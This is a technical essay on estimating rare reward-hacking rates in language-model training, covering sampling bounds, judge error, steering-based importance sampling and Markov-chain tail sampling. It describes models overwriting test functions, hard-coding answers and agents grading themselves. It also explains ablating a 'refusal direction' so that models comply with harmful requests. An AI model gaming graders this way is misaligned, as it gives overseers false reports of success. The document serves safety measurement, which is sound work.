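# Internal signals and rare-event sampling for estimating low-probability reward hacking

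## What is a rare reward-hacking rate, and what can plain sampling say about it?

Reward hacking means scoring well with a grader by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the intended task. It is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a language model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an update makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a stored answer or a second language model. Any of these can have flaws, and an answer that exploits one earns the same reward as one that does the task properly. A few trial runs are enough to expose some exploits. Others turn up once in ten thousand attempts, or once in a million, and these are harder to deal with because ordinary testing will usually miss them, but they may still occur in a long training run.

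In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems. Each prompt names the function that will check the answer, run_tests(), but leaves out its code. If the model's answer defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real tests. Even if the new function is a single line that does nothing, a wrong solution then gets the full 3.0 points for correctness. Nobody tells the model to do this. Overwriting the tests is an example of an exploit, a particular way of fooling a grader.

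In an earlier version of this testbed, the untrained model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. Hacking became dominant after roughly 80 to 100 training steps of 256 answers each. After 200 steps, the model hacked on about 79% of evaluation attempts, compared with about 0% for both the untrained model and a copy trained with the loophole closed. The evaluation used different function names from training, so the model had learned more than one memorised string. In the later version, Wong and colleagues repeated the training ten times. Hacks came to outnumber correct answers in every run on hard problems and in 60% of runs on an easier set.

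A rollout is one complete sampled attempt by the model at a prompt. A judge is the program or model that decides whether a rollout counts as a hack. It is separate from the grader, which assigns the reward. The hack rate is the probability that a rollout contains a reward hack. Plain sampling estimates this rate by drawing rollouts from the model itself and counting the hacks.

Reward hacking has a rate because a language model's output is random. The model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. It then converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random from them. The same prompt can therefore produce 9,999 legitimate programs and one that overwrites the tests. Plain sampling uses only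 the finished text, not the activations or logits.

### One prompt, the average, and the worst prompt

"The hack rate" can mean the rate p(x) on a single prompt x, the average rate (p(x₁) + … + p(xₘ))/m over a stated set of m prompts, or the maximum rate on any one prompt in that set.

The average rate can differ widely from the rate on a single problem. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a somewhat larger relative of the model above, on 125 competition programming problems with 32 rollouts each. The prompt asked the model to make the tests pass and didn't mention shortcuts. The paper's judge found 37 shortcuts in 4,000 rollouts, an average of 0.9%. All 37 came from just ten problems, where the average rate was nearly 12% (37 in 320), and at least one of those ten must have produced four or more shortcuts in its 32 rollouts.

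Agents on longer tasks show the same unevenness. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) covers 17 models with one session each on 38 tasks, and none of the instructions asked for hacking. The models hacked in 30.5% of the sessions on research-pipeline tasks and in 2.9% of those on task-specific ones. On a task that called for certifying a model, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. The choice of task explained much more of the variation than the choice of model, so the overall hacking rate from such a suite depends largely on which tasks it includes.

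Which rate matters depends on the use. A training run draws from its whole set of prompts, so its expected number of hacks is the number of rollouts times the average rate. For a user who sends the same kind of request all day, the rate on that prompt matters. Assurance against someone searching for weak spots requires the maximum rate across prompts, which is the hardest of the three to estimate by sampling. It takes many rollouts on every prompt, and the highest observed rate tends to overstate the true rate on that prompt, because a prompt can rank first partly by chance.

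### Why training can find what testing misses

Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model produces, so a grader flaw that the model never exploits is harmless in training, however badly the grader would handle it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines an exploit's exposure as the average number of rollouts per training step that use the exploit and are rewarded. This equals N × p × a, where N is the number of rollouts per step, p is the rate at which the model produces the exploit, and a is the probability that the grader accepts it.

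So it matters whether a run samples the exploit at all. If each of N rollouts independently has probability p of being a hack, the chance that none of them is equals (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the hacking rate p is 10⁻⁵, or one rollout in 100,000, a test of 1,000 rollouts before training has about a 1% chance of showing a hack. A training run of a million rollouts should contain about ten hacks, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000. Academic runs are smaller. Wong and colleagues used 400 steps of 256 rollouts, or 102,400 in total, which gives about one expected hack and a 64% chance of at least one.

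A single hack can have a large effect on training once it is sampled. Most of the experiments described so far use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a training method that compares each rollout with others on the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update reinforces that rollout. For groups of eight in which the grader accepts a share q, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted rollout as √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). When six of eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 0.54. When only one succeeds, it gets about 2.5, the largest value the formula allows. On a problem too hard for honest attempts, that one success may well be the exploit. In their main experiments, takeovers happened only on hard prompts, never on easy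 ones.

It is less clear whether a few such pushes are enough, and the evidence is mixed. For *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that runs reinforcement learning for others, secretly rewarded a one-billion-parameter model for using a chosen word in stories about an ancient forest. "Copper" appeared in 0.31% of stories at first and in half of them after 45 steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% after 100 steps and was still rising. The paper concludes that no hack is too rare to be learned and that rare ones only take longer, but its data don't cover hacks rare enough to show this. With 128 rollouts per step, even the rarest word tested appeared about once every five steps at first, and a rate of 10⁻⁵ is 160 times lower.

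Lyu and colleagues got a different result at rates closer to the range in question. Of 174,760 responses from their untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, 19 (roughly 1 in 10,000) belonged to any of 14 known families of exploit. In one run against an easily fooled grader, with nothing done to encourage hacking, five of 76,800 rollouts fell into those families, and no exploit came to dominate the model's responses. To study cases where one did, the researchers first had to plant the exploits through fine-tuning. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, also reports that producing reward hacking by reinforcement learning was harder than expected, and suggests that Qwen 3 models may not carry hacking over from one coding problem to the next.

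The starting rate also does not determine when hacking takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs, most of them with the same test-overwriting loophole, and found cases in which hacking took longer to take over in the model that hacked more at the start. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt all affected the timing. More rollouts per prompt could make hacking take over sooner, as expected if discovering the hack depends on how many samples are drawn. The formula above is best read as the chance that training samples a hack it could reinforce. Whether hacking then spreads depends on the grader, the difficulty of the prompts and some luck, and p itself drifts as the model changes.

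The formula is more useful for working out how low the hack rate p must be for a run of N rollouts. EleutherAI points out that a rate many orders of magnitude too low to matter at the number of completions in a run would be real grounds for reassurance. To keep the chance of even one hack below 5%, p must be under about 0.05/N, or 5 in 100 million for a million-rollout run. Developers need to know that the rate is that small, but they don't need a precise estimate of it.

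### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a tester draws n rollouts and finds no hacks. A model with true rate p would produce that result with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, so that any higher rate would have shown itself at least 19 times in 20:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to papers from 1934 and 1983, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes their use in medicine, where doctors must state the risk of complications that no patient has yet had.

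*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. Zero harmful answers in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers, and zero in 2,100, the largest suite it reviews, gives 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would have a 73% chance of giving none on a 313-prompt benchmark. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts.

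Before settling on their final set-up, Jiang and colleagues tried a prompt that only told the model it could not edit the tests, and saw no cheating in 160 rollouts. By the bound, this shows only that the rate was probably below 1.9%, so the model might still cheat under such a prompt. In the later pool of 4,000 rollouts described above, which used a similarly neutral prompt, the model cheated 0.9% of the time, which is within the bound. At that rate, 160 independent rollouts would contain no cheating about 23% of the time.

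Independence matters here because hacks cluster on particular prompts, so a tester learns little about other prompts from repeated rollouts on one. If the 160 rollouts had covered only five of the 125 problems, there would have been about a two-in-three chance of missing all ten hackable problems. The 3/n bound still holds for the average rate over a fixed list of prompts if each prompt gets the same number of rollouts, and uneven rates across prompts only make it more conservative. The bound does not extend to new prompts, for which the number of distinct prompts tested matters more than the number of rollouts.

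The bound is much weaker for single prompts. Deng and colleagues sampled the untrained model 1,024 times on each of 992 problems, more than a million rollouts in all. If every rollout had been clean, the average rate over the problems would have been below about 3 in a million. But 1,024 clean rollouts on one problem only rule out rates above 0.29% for that problem. Their simulator uses the logarithms of these rates, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so they replaced each zero with a small positive number. This is reasonable, but the analyst has to choose that number because the samples don't provide it.

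The same weakness applies when a tester wants to rule out exploits one by one. If other hacks turned up in the sample, a claim about several unseen types at once needs a higher upper bound. A simple correction for k types replaces 3/n with ln(20k)/n. For the 26 types in EleutherAI's collection of coding exploits, that is about 6.3/n.

The reward-hacking rate must be below about 0.05/N to keep the chance of any hack in a training run of N rollouts under about 5%. By the bound above, showing this with plain sampling takes about 3 ÷ (0.05/N) = 60N rollouts without a hack, or about 60 times as many rollouts as the training run itself.

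### The cost of an actual estimate

Plain sampling can put an upper bound on the hack rate p even when no rollout is a hack, but a useful estimate of p requires hits. If k of n rollouts are hacks, the estimate is k/n and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative error, which is about 1/√(np) when p is small. Since np is the expected number of hits, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 hits, or about 100/p rollouts.

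| True hack rate | Chance that 1,000 rollouts show no hack | Clean rollouts needed for a 95% bound at this rate | Rollouts needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 10 million |

The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues collected contained a little over 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours, including training. Their models were small (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and gave short answers. Ten million rollouts, about half that total, would go toward estimating a single rate for one model at one point in its training. Running that many would be infeasible for an agent that works for hours on each task.

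In practice people work with less data. In one experiment, EleutherAI drew 64 completions per problem at each of several early checkpoints in a model's training, and at the first checkpoint it found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. The natural estimate is 0.02%, but an exact 95% interval runs from about 0.002% to 0.07%, a thirtyfold range. The two exploits were also of different types, so any estimate for a single type rests on one event. If the next checkpoint had shown four exploits, nobody could have told whether the rate had doubled or the difference was noise. This uncertainty is the reason to use importance sampling, which draws from another distribution where hacks are common and then reweights the results, or other methods that try to get more information from each rollout.

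### When the judge errs more often than the model hacks

All of this arithmetic assumes that the judge is right. Let s be the share of real hacks it catches and f the share of honest rollouts it wrongly flags. The rate it reports is then

s × p + f × (1 − p).

If p = 10⁻⁵ and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of honest rollouts, a million rollouts will produce about ten hacks and a thousand false alarms. The reported rate will be about 0.1% whether or not the model ever hacks. More sampling does not help, because the estimate converges to a value that is mostly the judge's error.

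Subtracting f from the observed rate works poorly. Even if f is known exactly, the number of false alarms fluctuates by about √(nf), which must be small compared with the np real hacks. For 10% relative error, this takes about 100f/p² rollouts, which here is a billion, a hundred times what a perfect judge would need. In practice, f must also be estimated from rollouts known to be honest, and the rule of three applies to that estimate too. Lyu and colleagues checked their rule-based detectors on 12,500 reference solutions and got no false flags. Even that result only bounds f at 0.024%, which is 24 times a hack rate of 10⁻⁵. The reference solutions also came from datasets rather than the model under test, whose honest answers may look stranger.

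Language-model judges are further from the accuracy needed. Jiang and colleagues had two different models label 107,035 rollouts, and the models agreed on 95.9%. A human audit of 305 rollouts agreed with the final labels on 97.0%. Shortcuts were common in those pools and many disagreements were presumably about borderline cases, so the 3% or 4% disagreement is not an estimate of f. But it is hard to see how these figures could support a rate of 1 in 100,000, or even the second digit of 0.9%.

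Some reported rates differ because of how papers define reward hacking rather than how accurately they measure it. A model may overwrite the tests and still fail, or overwrite them and also solve the problem. Wong and colleagues reserve "reward hacking" for wrong solutions that pass the model's own tests. Deng and colleagues, studying the same loophole, also count failed attempts and correct solutions that come with a rigged test function. The definition can change the rate a lot. Where the model could edit its tests, Jiang and colleagues labelled 16.3% of rollouts as attempted shortcuts and 2.2% as successful ones. Their 0.9% under the neutral prompt also counts attempts, and only about half of those 37 attempts passed the visible tests. Reinforcement learning rewards only the attempts that the grader accepts. In the exposure formula, p is the rate of attempts, while the rate of successful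 attempts is already roughly p × a. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends against pooling hack rates from different protocols and asks reports to state their unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit.

A program that checks for one specific exploit, such as a redefined test function in a solution that fails the real tests, can bring f close to zero, but it counts only that exploit. Another option is to have a careful reader review everything the first judge flags. A thousand flagged rollouts per million is few enough to review, and the reader can rule out most of them. But the reader has to be very accurate. If they mistake one in a hundred false alarms for a hack, about ten false alarms will remain, as many as the real hacks. Reviewing flagged rollouts also cannot recover the hacks that the judge missed. Estimating how many it missed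 requires sampling from the rollouts it did not flag, where hacks are rarer still.

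## How does importance sampling reach rarer outputs with fewer samples?

Plain sampling produces almost entirely honest rollouts. Importance sampling draws rollouts from a different distribution, called the proposal, and reweights the results. It can do this because a language model assigns an exact probability to any text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The ratio of a rollout's probabilities under two versions of a model is therefore how many times as often one version produces it as the other.

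Take a single prompt. Let P(y) be the original model's probability of producing the rollout y and Q(y) the proposal's. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as a hack and 0 otherwise. The hack rate p is the sum of P(y) over all hacks. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) changes nothing:

p = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over rollouts from the proposal. The ratio w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the importance weight. To estimate p, draw n rollouts from the proposal, add up the weights of the hacks and divide by n:

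estimate = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ).

Each term has expected value p, so the estimate does too, which makes it unbiased however small n is. This only requires the proposal to give some probability to every hack the original model can produce. The proposal may leave out honest rollouts altogether.

Suppose a model hacks once in 100,000 rollouts, and the proposal makes every hack exactly 10,000 times as likely, so one in ten rollouts drawn from it is a hack. Every hack then has a weight of 1/10,000. A thousand draws give about 100 hacks, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need ten million rollouts to reach the same relative error.

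The best possible proposal is Q*(y) = P(y) h(y)/p, which produces only hacks, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, call this the zero-variance distribution. Nobody can use it directly, because computing it requires p, the probability being estimated. A good proposal approximates it by producing hacks often and in proportions similar to the original model's. Sampling from the proposal easily shows how often it hacks, but the proportions are hard to check because nobody has seen the original model's hacks.

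### Why the weights vary so much

A rollout's weight is a product with one factor per token, so small mismatches compound. For example, a proposal might always hack but give each token a probability that is typically about 10% above or below the ideal one. If the mismatches at different tokens are independent, the weight is typically off by a factor of 2.7 over 100 tokens, 24 over 1,000 tokens and 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. The average then depends on a few enormous weights that most runs never draw.

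Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples this takes. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. To compute it, take samples from the first distribution and average the logarithm of their probability under the first divided by their probability under the second. For a rare event, the first distribution is the original model restricted to its own hacks, which is the ideal proposal Q*, and the second is the proposal actually in use. If L is the divergence between them, the required number of samples is roughly

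n ≈ e^L.

The threshold is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. If the log-ratio typically varies by s around its average, a sample somewhat larger than e^(L+s) is enough, but one somewhat smaller than e^(L−s) is not.

Plain sampling is the special case in which the proposal is the original model. Every hack is then 1/p times as likely under Q* as under the model, so L = log(1/p) and n ≈ 1/p, as expected. A proposal that works well on short answers can be useless on long ones. In the example with 10% mismatches, and with normally distributed log-ratios, L is 0.5 for 100 tokens, 5 for 1,000 and 50 for 10,000, which require about 2, 150 and 5 × 10²¹ samples respectively.

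Beh and colleagues replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition. It uses the probability of a hack under Q* divided by its probability under the proposal. The ratio of the estimate to the true rate approaches 1 only if n far exceeds this quotient for nearly all hacks that the original model produces. So a proposal that hacks much less often than the original model can fail where plain sampling succeeds. Hacking more often does not guarantee an improvement either, because the condition depends on how often the proposal produces the hacks that the original model would have produced.

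### A toy case with two routes

In this invented example, a model can fool its grader either by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests (route A) or by overwriting the test function (route B). The proposal distribution makes route B very common but happens to suppress route A.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the original model | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Rate in the proposal | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
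| Importance weight | 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Expected hits in 1,000 draws from the proposal | 0.0001 | 100 |

The true hack rate is just over 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from route A. In a typical run of 1,000 draws from the proposal, about 100 rollouts hack by route B and none by route A. The estimate is then 100 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 1,000, or 10⁻⁸, which is 10,000 times too low. About once in 10,000 runs, a single rollout hacks by route A. It has a weight of 1,000, so it adds 1,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1, to the estimate, which would mean that the model nearly always hacks. The method is unbiased because the estimates average just over 10⁻⁴ across all runs, but almost all of them are far too low and the rest are far too high.

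A typical run shows no sign of the problem. The hundred hits have equal weights, and the usual formula puts the relative error at about 10%. A tester would report a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, and ten repeats would probably give similar estimates. Plain sampling would do better here. It finds route A about once in 10,000 rollouts, while sampling from the proposal finds it about once in ten million, even though the proposal's overall hack rate is a thousand times the original model's.

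Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance is an unreliable test of convergence in general. For any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, not on how hard the problem is. They suggest instead measuring the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated runs, with a cutoff of, say, 0.01. This catches the common case where a few weights dominate, but it can miss a region that the proposal hardly ever visits, as one of their own counterexamples shows. In the toy case, 10,000 draws would give about 1,000 hits of equal weight, so the largest would supply only 0.1% of the total and the run would easily pass.

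If rollouts sampled from a proposal contain no hacks, the rule of three bounds only the proposal's hack rate. That bound is weak evidence about the original model's rate unless the tester knows that the proposal makes every kind of hack more likely.

One partial remedy is to draw half of the rollouts from the original model and treat the two halves as one mixed proposal. Every rollout then has at least half its original probability under this mixture, so no weight can exceed 2, and the estimate can't be much worse than plain sampling with half the budget. In the toy case, the 500 plain draws still have only about a 5% chance of hitting route A. But the weight of 1,000 falls to at most 2, and if none of those 500 draws contains a reward hack, they support a valid upper bound of 0.6%.

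### Building a proposal by steering

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a chat model gives a harmful answer to a particular query by applying importance sampling to whole answers. They do not test reward hacking, but the method needs only a prompt, a judge and a way to make the behaviour being measured more common.

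Their proposal is the original model with its activations altered by a steering vector, a direction in the activations that makes a behaviour more or less likely. For harmful requests, they use a known procedure to find a "refusal direction". They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and record the activations at the formatting tokens just before the answer begins. They then subtract the harmless average from the harmful average to get one candidate direction for each layer and token position. They keep a candidate that passes three checks on another 32 instructions of each kind: removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests, removing it barely changes the outputs on harmless ones, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

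To build the proposal, they remove part of this direction r from the activations a at every layer and token:

new a = a − λ (r · a) r.

The vector r has length 1, and r · a measures how strongly the direction is present. λ sets the steering strength, with λ = 0 leaving the model unchanged and λ = 1 removing the direction. Raising λ makes harmful answers more common, but it also moves the steered model's wording away from the original's, which makes the weights more variable. Two adjustments keep the proposal closer to the original model.

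The first is mixing, in which the sampler blends the two models' probabilities at each token, with a share α from the original and 1 − α from the steered version. No token then falls below α times its original probability, so every weight is finite. But this limit applies to each token separately, so a rollout of T tokens can have a weight as large as (1/α)^T, which is about 10³⁰ for α = 0.5 and 100 tokens. Mixing whole rollouts, as in the toy case, would cap the weight at 1/α, which is 2 for the same α.

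The second adjustment is to switch models partway through an answer. The steered model writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. After the switch, each token is sampled with its original probability, so the ratio is 1 and only the opening tokens affect the weight. This works well for refusals because a refusal usually appears in the first words, and once the steered model has begun to comply, the original may well continue. It may work less well for reward hacking, since a model can start hard-coding a test answer after hundreds of tokens of legitimate work.

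Angell and colleagues choose the remaining three settings (the steering strength, the mixing share and the switch point) by the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal one. The same divergence determines the required sample size in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem. Since nobody can sample from the ideal proposal, the team generates answers under randomly chosen settings, keeps those the judge flags, and weights each by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the random settings. They then pick the settings that give these answers the highest weighted average log-probability. Scoring each candidate takes one pass over the stored answers and no new generation. The team chose the settings using 10% of the queries and applied them to the full set.

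How well the method chooses settings depends on which answers the random settings produce. If none of these settings produces route A, route A does not enter the score, and the method will pick a proposal tuned to route B.

This proposal is built from activations, so even this form of "cleverer sampling" uses the model's internals. The activations only help produce the rare answers, and the estimate itself is calculated from the judge's labels and the two models' token probabilities. A poorly chosen steering vector makes the estimate noisier without changing its expected value, and nobody has to understand what the vector represents. Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives that don't use activations, and a prefill containing reasoning in favour of an exploit is another. Their experiments use only steering, so they don't show whether steering beats a well-chosen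 prompt.

### What Angell and colleagues found

The main test used 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). The five safety-trained models had between one and about fourteen billion parameters. A small model fine-tuned for the purpose scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

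The table shows the share of queries that got a harmful answer when each model chose the likeliest token each time, and the share that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples, drawn without importance sampling.

| Model | Single answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
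| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful answer on about 63% of perfectly safe queries. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B suggest that its false-positive rate is lower than that, at least on their refusals. Still, the importance-sampling estimates and the reference use the same judge, so they can agree and both be wrong.

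The team then drew 1,000 answers per query from the steered proposal and compared the estimates with those from 10,000 plain samples. For most queries, the two estimates were close. With as few as 500 draws, the method could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, where 500 plain samples would usually contain no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, based on using 1,000 or 500 draws in place of 10,000. On every model, the settings picked by cross-entropy gave the lowest error against the reference among the steering strengths they compared.

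They repeated the exercise on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), both of which arise from innocent questions. They used 20 leading questions for each behaviour, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. This time they made the steering vectors by contrasting the model's own answers that showed the trait with those that did not, and they added the vector instead of removing it. A larger language model judged whether each answer was coherent and showed the trait. On both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer of the two behaviours.

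A 20-fold saving is useful but modest at the rates that matter in training. It would cut the number of clean rollouts needed to clear a million-rollout run from 60 million to three million, but a clean sample from a steered model would not support the same bound. Bigger savings are possible in principle, since the advantage of a good proposal grows as the event gets rarer, but demonstrating them requires a reference estimate of the rarer events.

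### How far the reference reaches

Ten thousand plain samples are a good reference for a rate of 1%, where they give about 100 hits, but a poor one for a rate of 10⁻⁴, where they give about one. With one hit, the exact 95% interval runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of more than 200. With no hits, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues left queries with no hits out of the comparison because their plot needed a positive reference value, and they raised any estimate below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶. These choices are reasonable for a plot, but they mean the comparison covers the queries where importance sampling was needed least.

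Some of the reported estimates are far lower. For a query asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method put Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5.0 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, plain sampling would need about 200 billion answers to expect one harmful one. Finding no harmful answers in 10,000 plain samples would be compatible with a true rate 60 million times higher than the estimate. The estimate may be right, but a proposal that misses the way the model usually arrives at a harmful answer would also give a very small number, as in the toy case, and no published check distinguishes between the two explanations.

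That query comes from an experiment on wording. The team had Grok-3, another language model, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries and estimated the harm probability for every one. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. Rewording the query above to ask about "ways to belittle someone based on their gender" raised the estimate for Phi-4 from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

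Plain sampling independently supports the high end of these shifts. On a subset of 100 queries, the team drew 100 plain samples for each original wording and 100 for its paraphrase with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the paraphrases. The figures were 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 5% and 31% for Phi-4. The method therefore seems good at finding dangerous wordings, even if its smallest estimates are uncertain. If the same holds for reward hacking, an accurate rate for one phrasing of a coding task would be a poor guide to the rate for another.

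Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the worst case over new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose harm probability is at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of queries exceed the threshold, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The team pooled the 7,725 paraphrases, estimated F from a random 30% of them and predicted the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but this was an easy version of the problem. With 25 paraphrases of each query and a random split, nearly every original query would have had paraphrases in both parts, so the new queries were mostly new wordings of familiar requests. The same estimator also produced the rates for both parts, so the comparison would not reveal any error common to both.

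All of these tests used a single question and answer, from models that did not reason at length before answering. The formula extends easily to reasoning models, where the weight also includes a factor for every reasoning token, and to conversations, where the weight multiplies across the model's turns. The user's turns cancel out because the same simulated user writes them in both cases, and the outputs of an agent's tools would cancel in the same way. However, reward hacking of practical interest often happens in rollouts with thousands of tokens of reasoning and code, and at that length the toy calculation above went from 150 samples to 5 × 10²¹. Switching back to the original model early would keep the weights under control, but only if a few early tokens are enough to make the exploit likely.

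### Searching with a Markov chain

Another approach avoids building an altered model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow methods that physicists and chemists use to study rare molecular events. They give each completion y a numerical score s(y) and define a series of tilted distributions:

P_b(y) = P(y) × e^(b × s(y)) / Z(b).

The bias b sets how strongly the distribution favours high scores, and Z(b) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The distribution is the original model's when b = 0 and favours low scores when b is negative.

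Z(b) is unknown, so the method cannot draw from P_b directly. Instead, it runs a Markov chain, a sequence in which each sample is a random change to the one before. At each step, the sampler cuts the current completion at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. When b is positive, the chain always moves to the new version if it scores higher. If it scores lower, the chain moves to it with probability e^(b × (new score − old score)) and otherwise stays where it is. The model's token probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model wrote the new ending. The method therefore needs only completions, not weights, activations or logits, so outside researchers could use it on a closed model.

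In a conference talk on the work, Dorman and colleagues give an example of a chain that favours harder-to-read text. It starts from a sentence about a cloudy blue sky with a readability score of −3.86. The model rewrites the ending so that the sky is "blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26, and the chain accepts the change. The next rewrite replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and scores 0.91. The rule accepts this drop with probability 0.87, but the random number drawn is 0.94, so the chain keeps "dazzling".

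Running the chain at a series of increasing biases produces samples that reach further into the tail. To turn these samples into probabilities, the researchers need the constants Z(b). Neighbouring biases produce overlapping sets of completions, so the researchers can estimate the ratio between their constants from the overlap. Since Z(0) is 1, these ratios determine all the other constants. A standard technique from chemistry, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, solves for all the constants together. Each sample then gets an importance weight, as before, with the tilted distributions together serving as the proposal.

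The test model was TinyStories-8M, which has eight million parameters and writes children's stories. It generated 100-token completions of a fixed opening about a rhinoceros in a forest. One score was the automated readability index, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the age a reader would need to be. The other was the log-probability of the completion. Each method generated about 400 million tokens per score. This produced 4.2 million completions with plain sampling and about eight million with the chains, because each chain step rewrote only half of a completion on average.

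Plain sampling ran out of examples in the tails, while the chains estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude lower. In the talk, Dorman and colleagues report probabilities down to 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples and describe this as a 10⁸-fold improvement. That factor compares 10⁻¹⁴ with one in a million, the lowest probability a plain sample of this size could be expected to show. The method also outperformed plain sampling in nearly all cases on four other prompts.

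The team could not directly check estimates as small as 10⁻¹⁴, as was also true of Angell and colleagues' smallest estimates, so they checked whether their results were consistent with each other. They ran several independent chains and discarded biases at which the chains had not settled on the same distribution. They also compared results from the first half of the steps with results from all the steps. In the far tails, some estimates changed by nearly their own size. The team concludes that these values are probably right to an order of magnitude, which would be good enough for many safety purposes.

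The chains also showed what the rare completions looked like. Many of the hardest to read were long repetitions of one syllable, which the model gave a surprisingly high probability. This detail is useful for designing a filter, and a rate alone would not have revealed it. But strongly biased chains often got stuck in such text because almost any rewrite scored worse.

Applying this to reward hacking would take more work, because a judge's verdict is yes or no, while the readability index rises by degrees. If every honest rollout scores 0, the chain accepts one honest rewrite after another until it finds a hack by luck, much like plain sampling. Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother substitute that rises as a completion gets closer to the event, such as a count of suspicious words or the output of a reward model. It has to rise for every important kind of hack, or the chain will sample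 some kinds too often and others too rarely. Long rollouts are also a problem, because the chain rarely changes their early tokens. A random cut seldom falls near the beginning, and when it does, the rewrite discards nearly everything that earned the high score.

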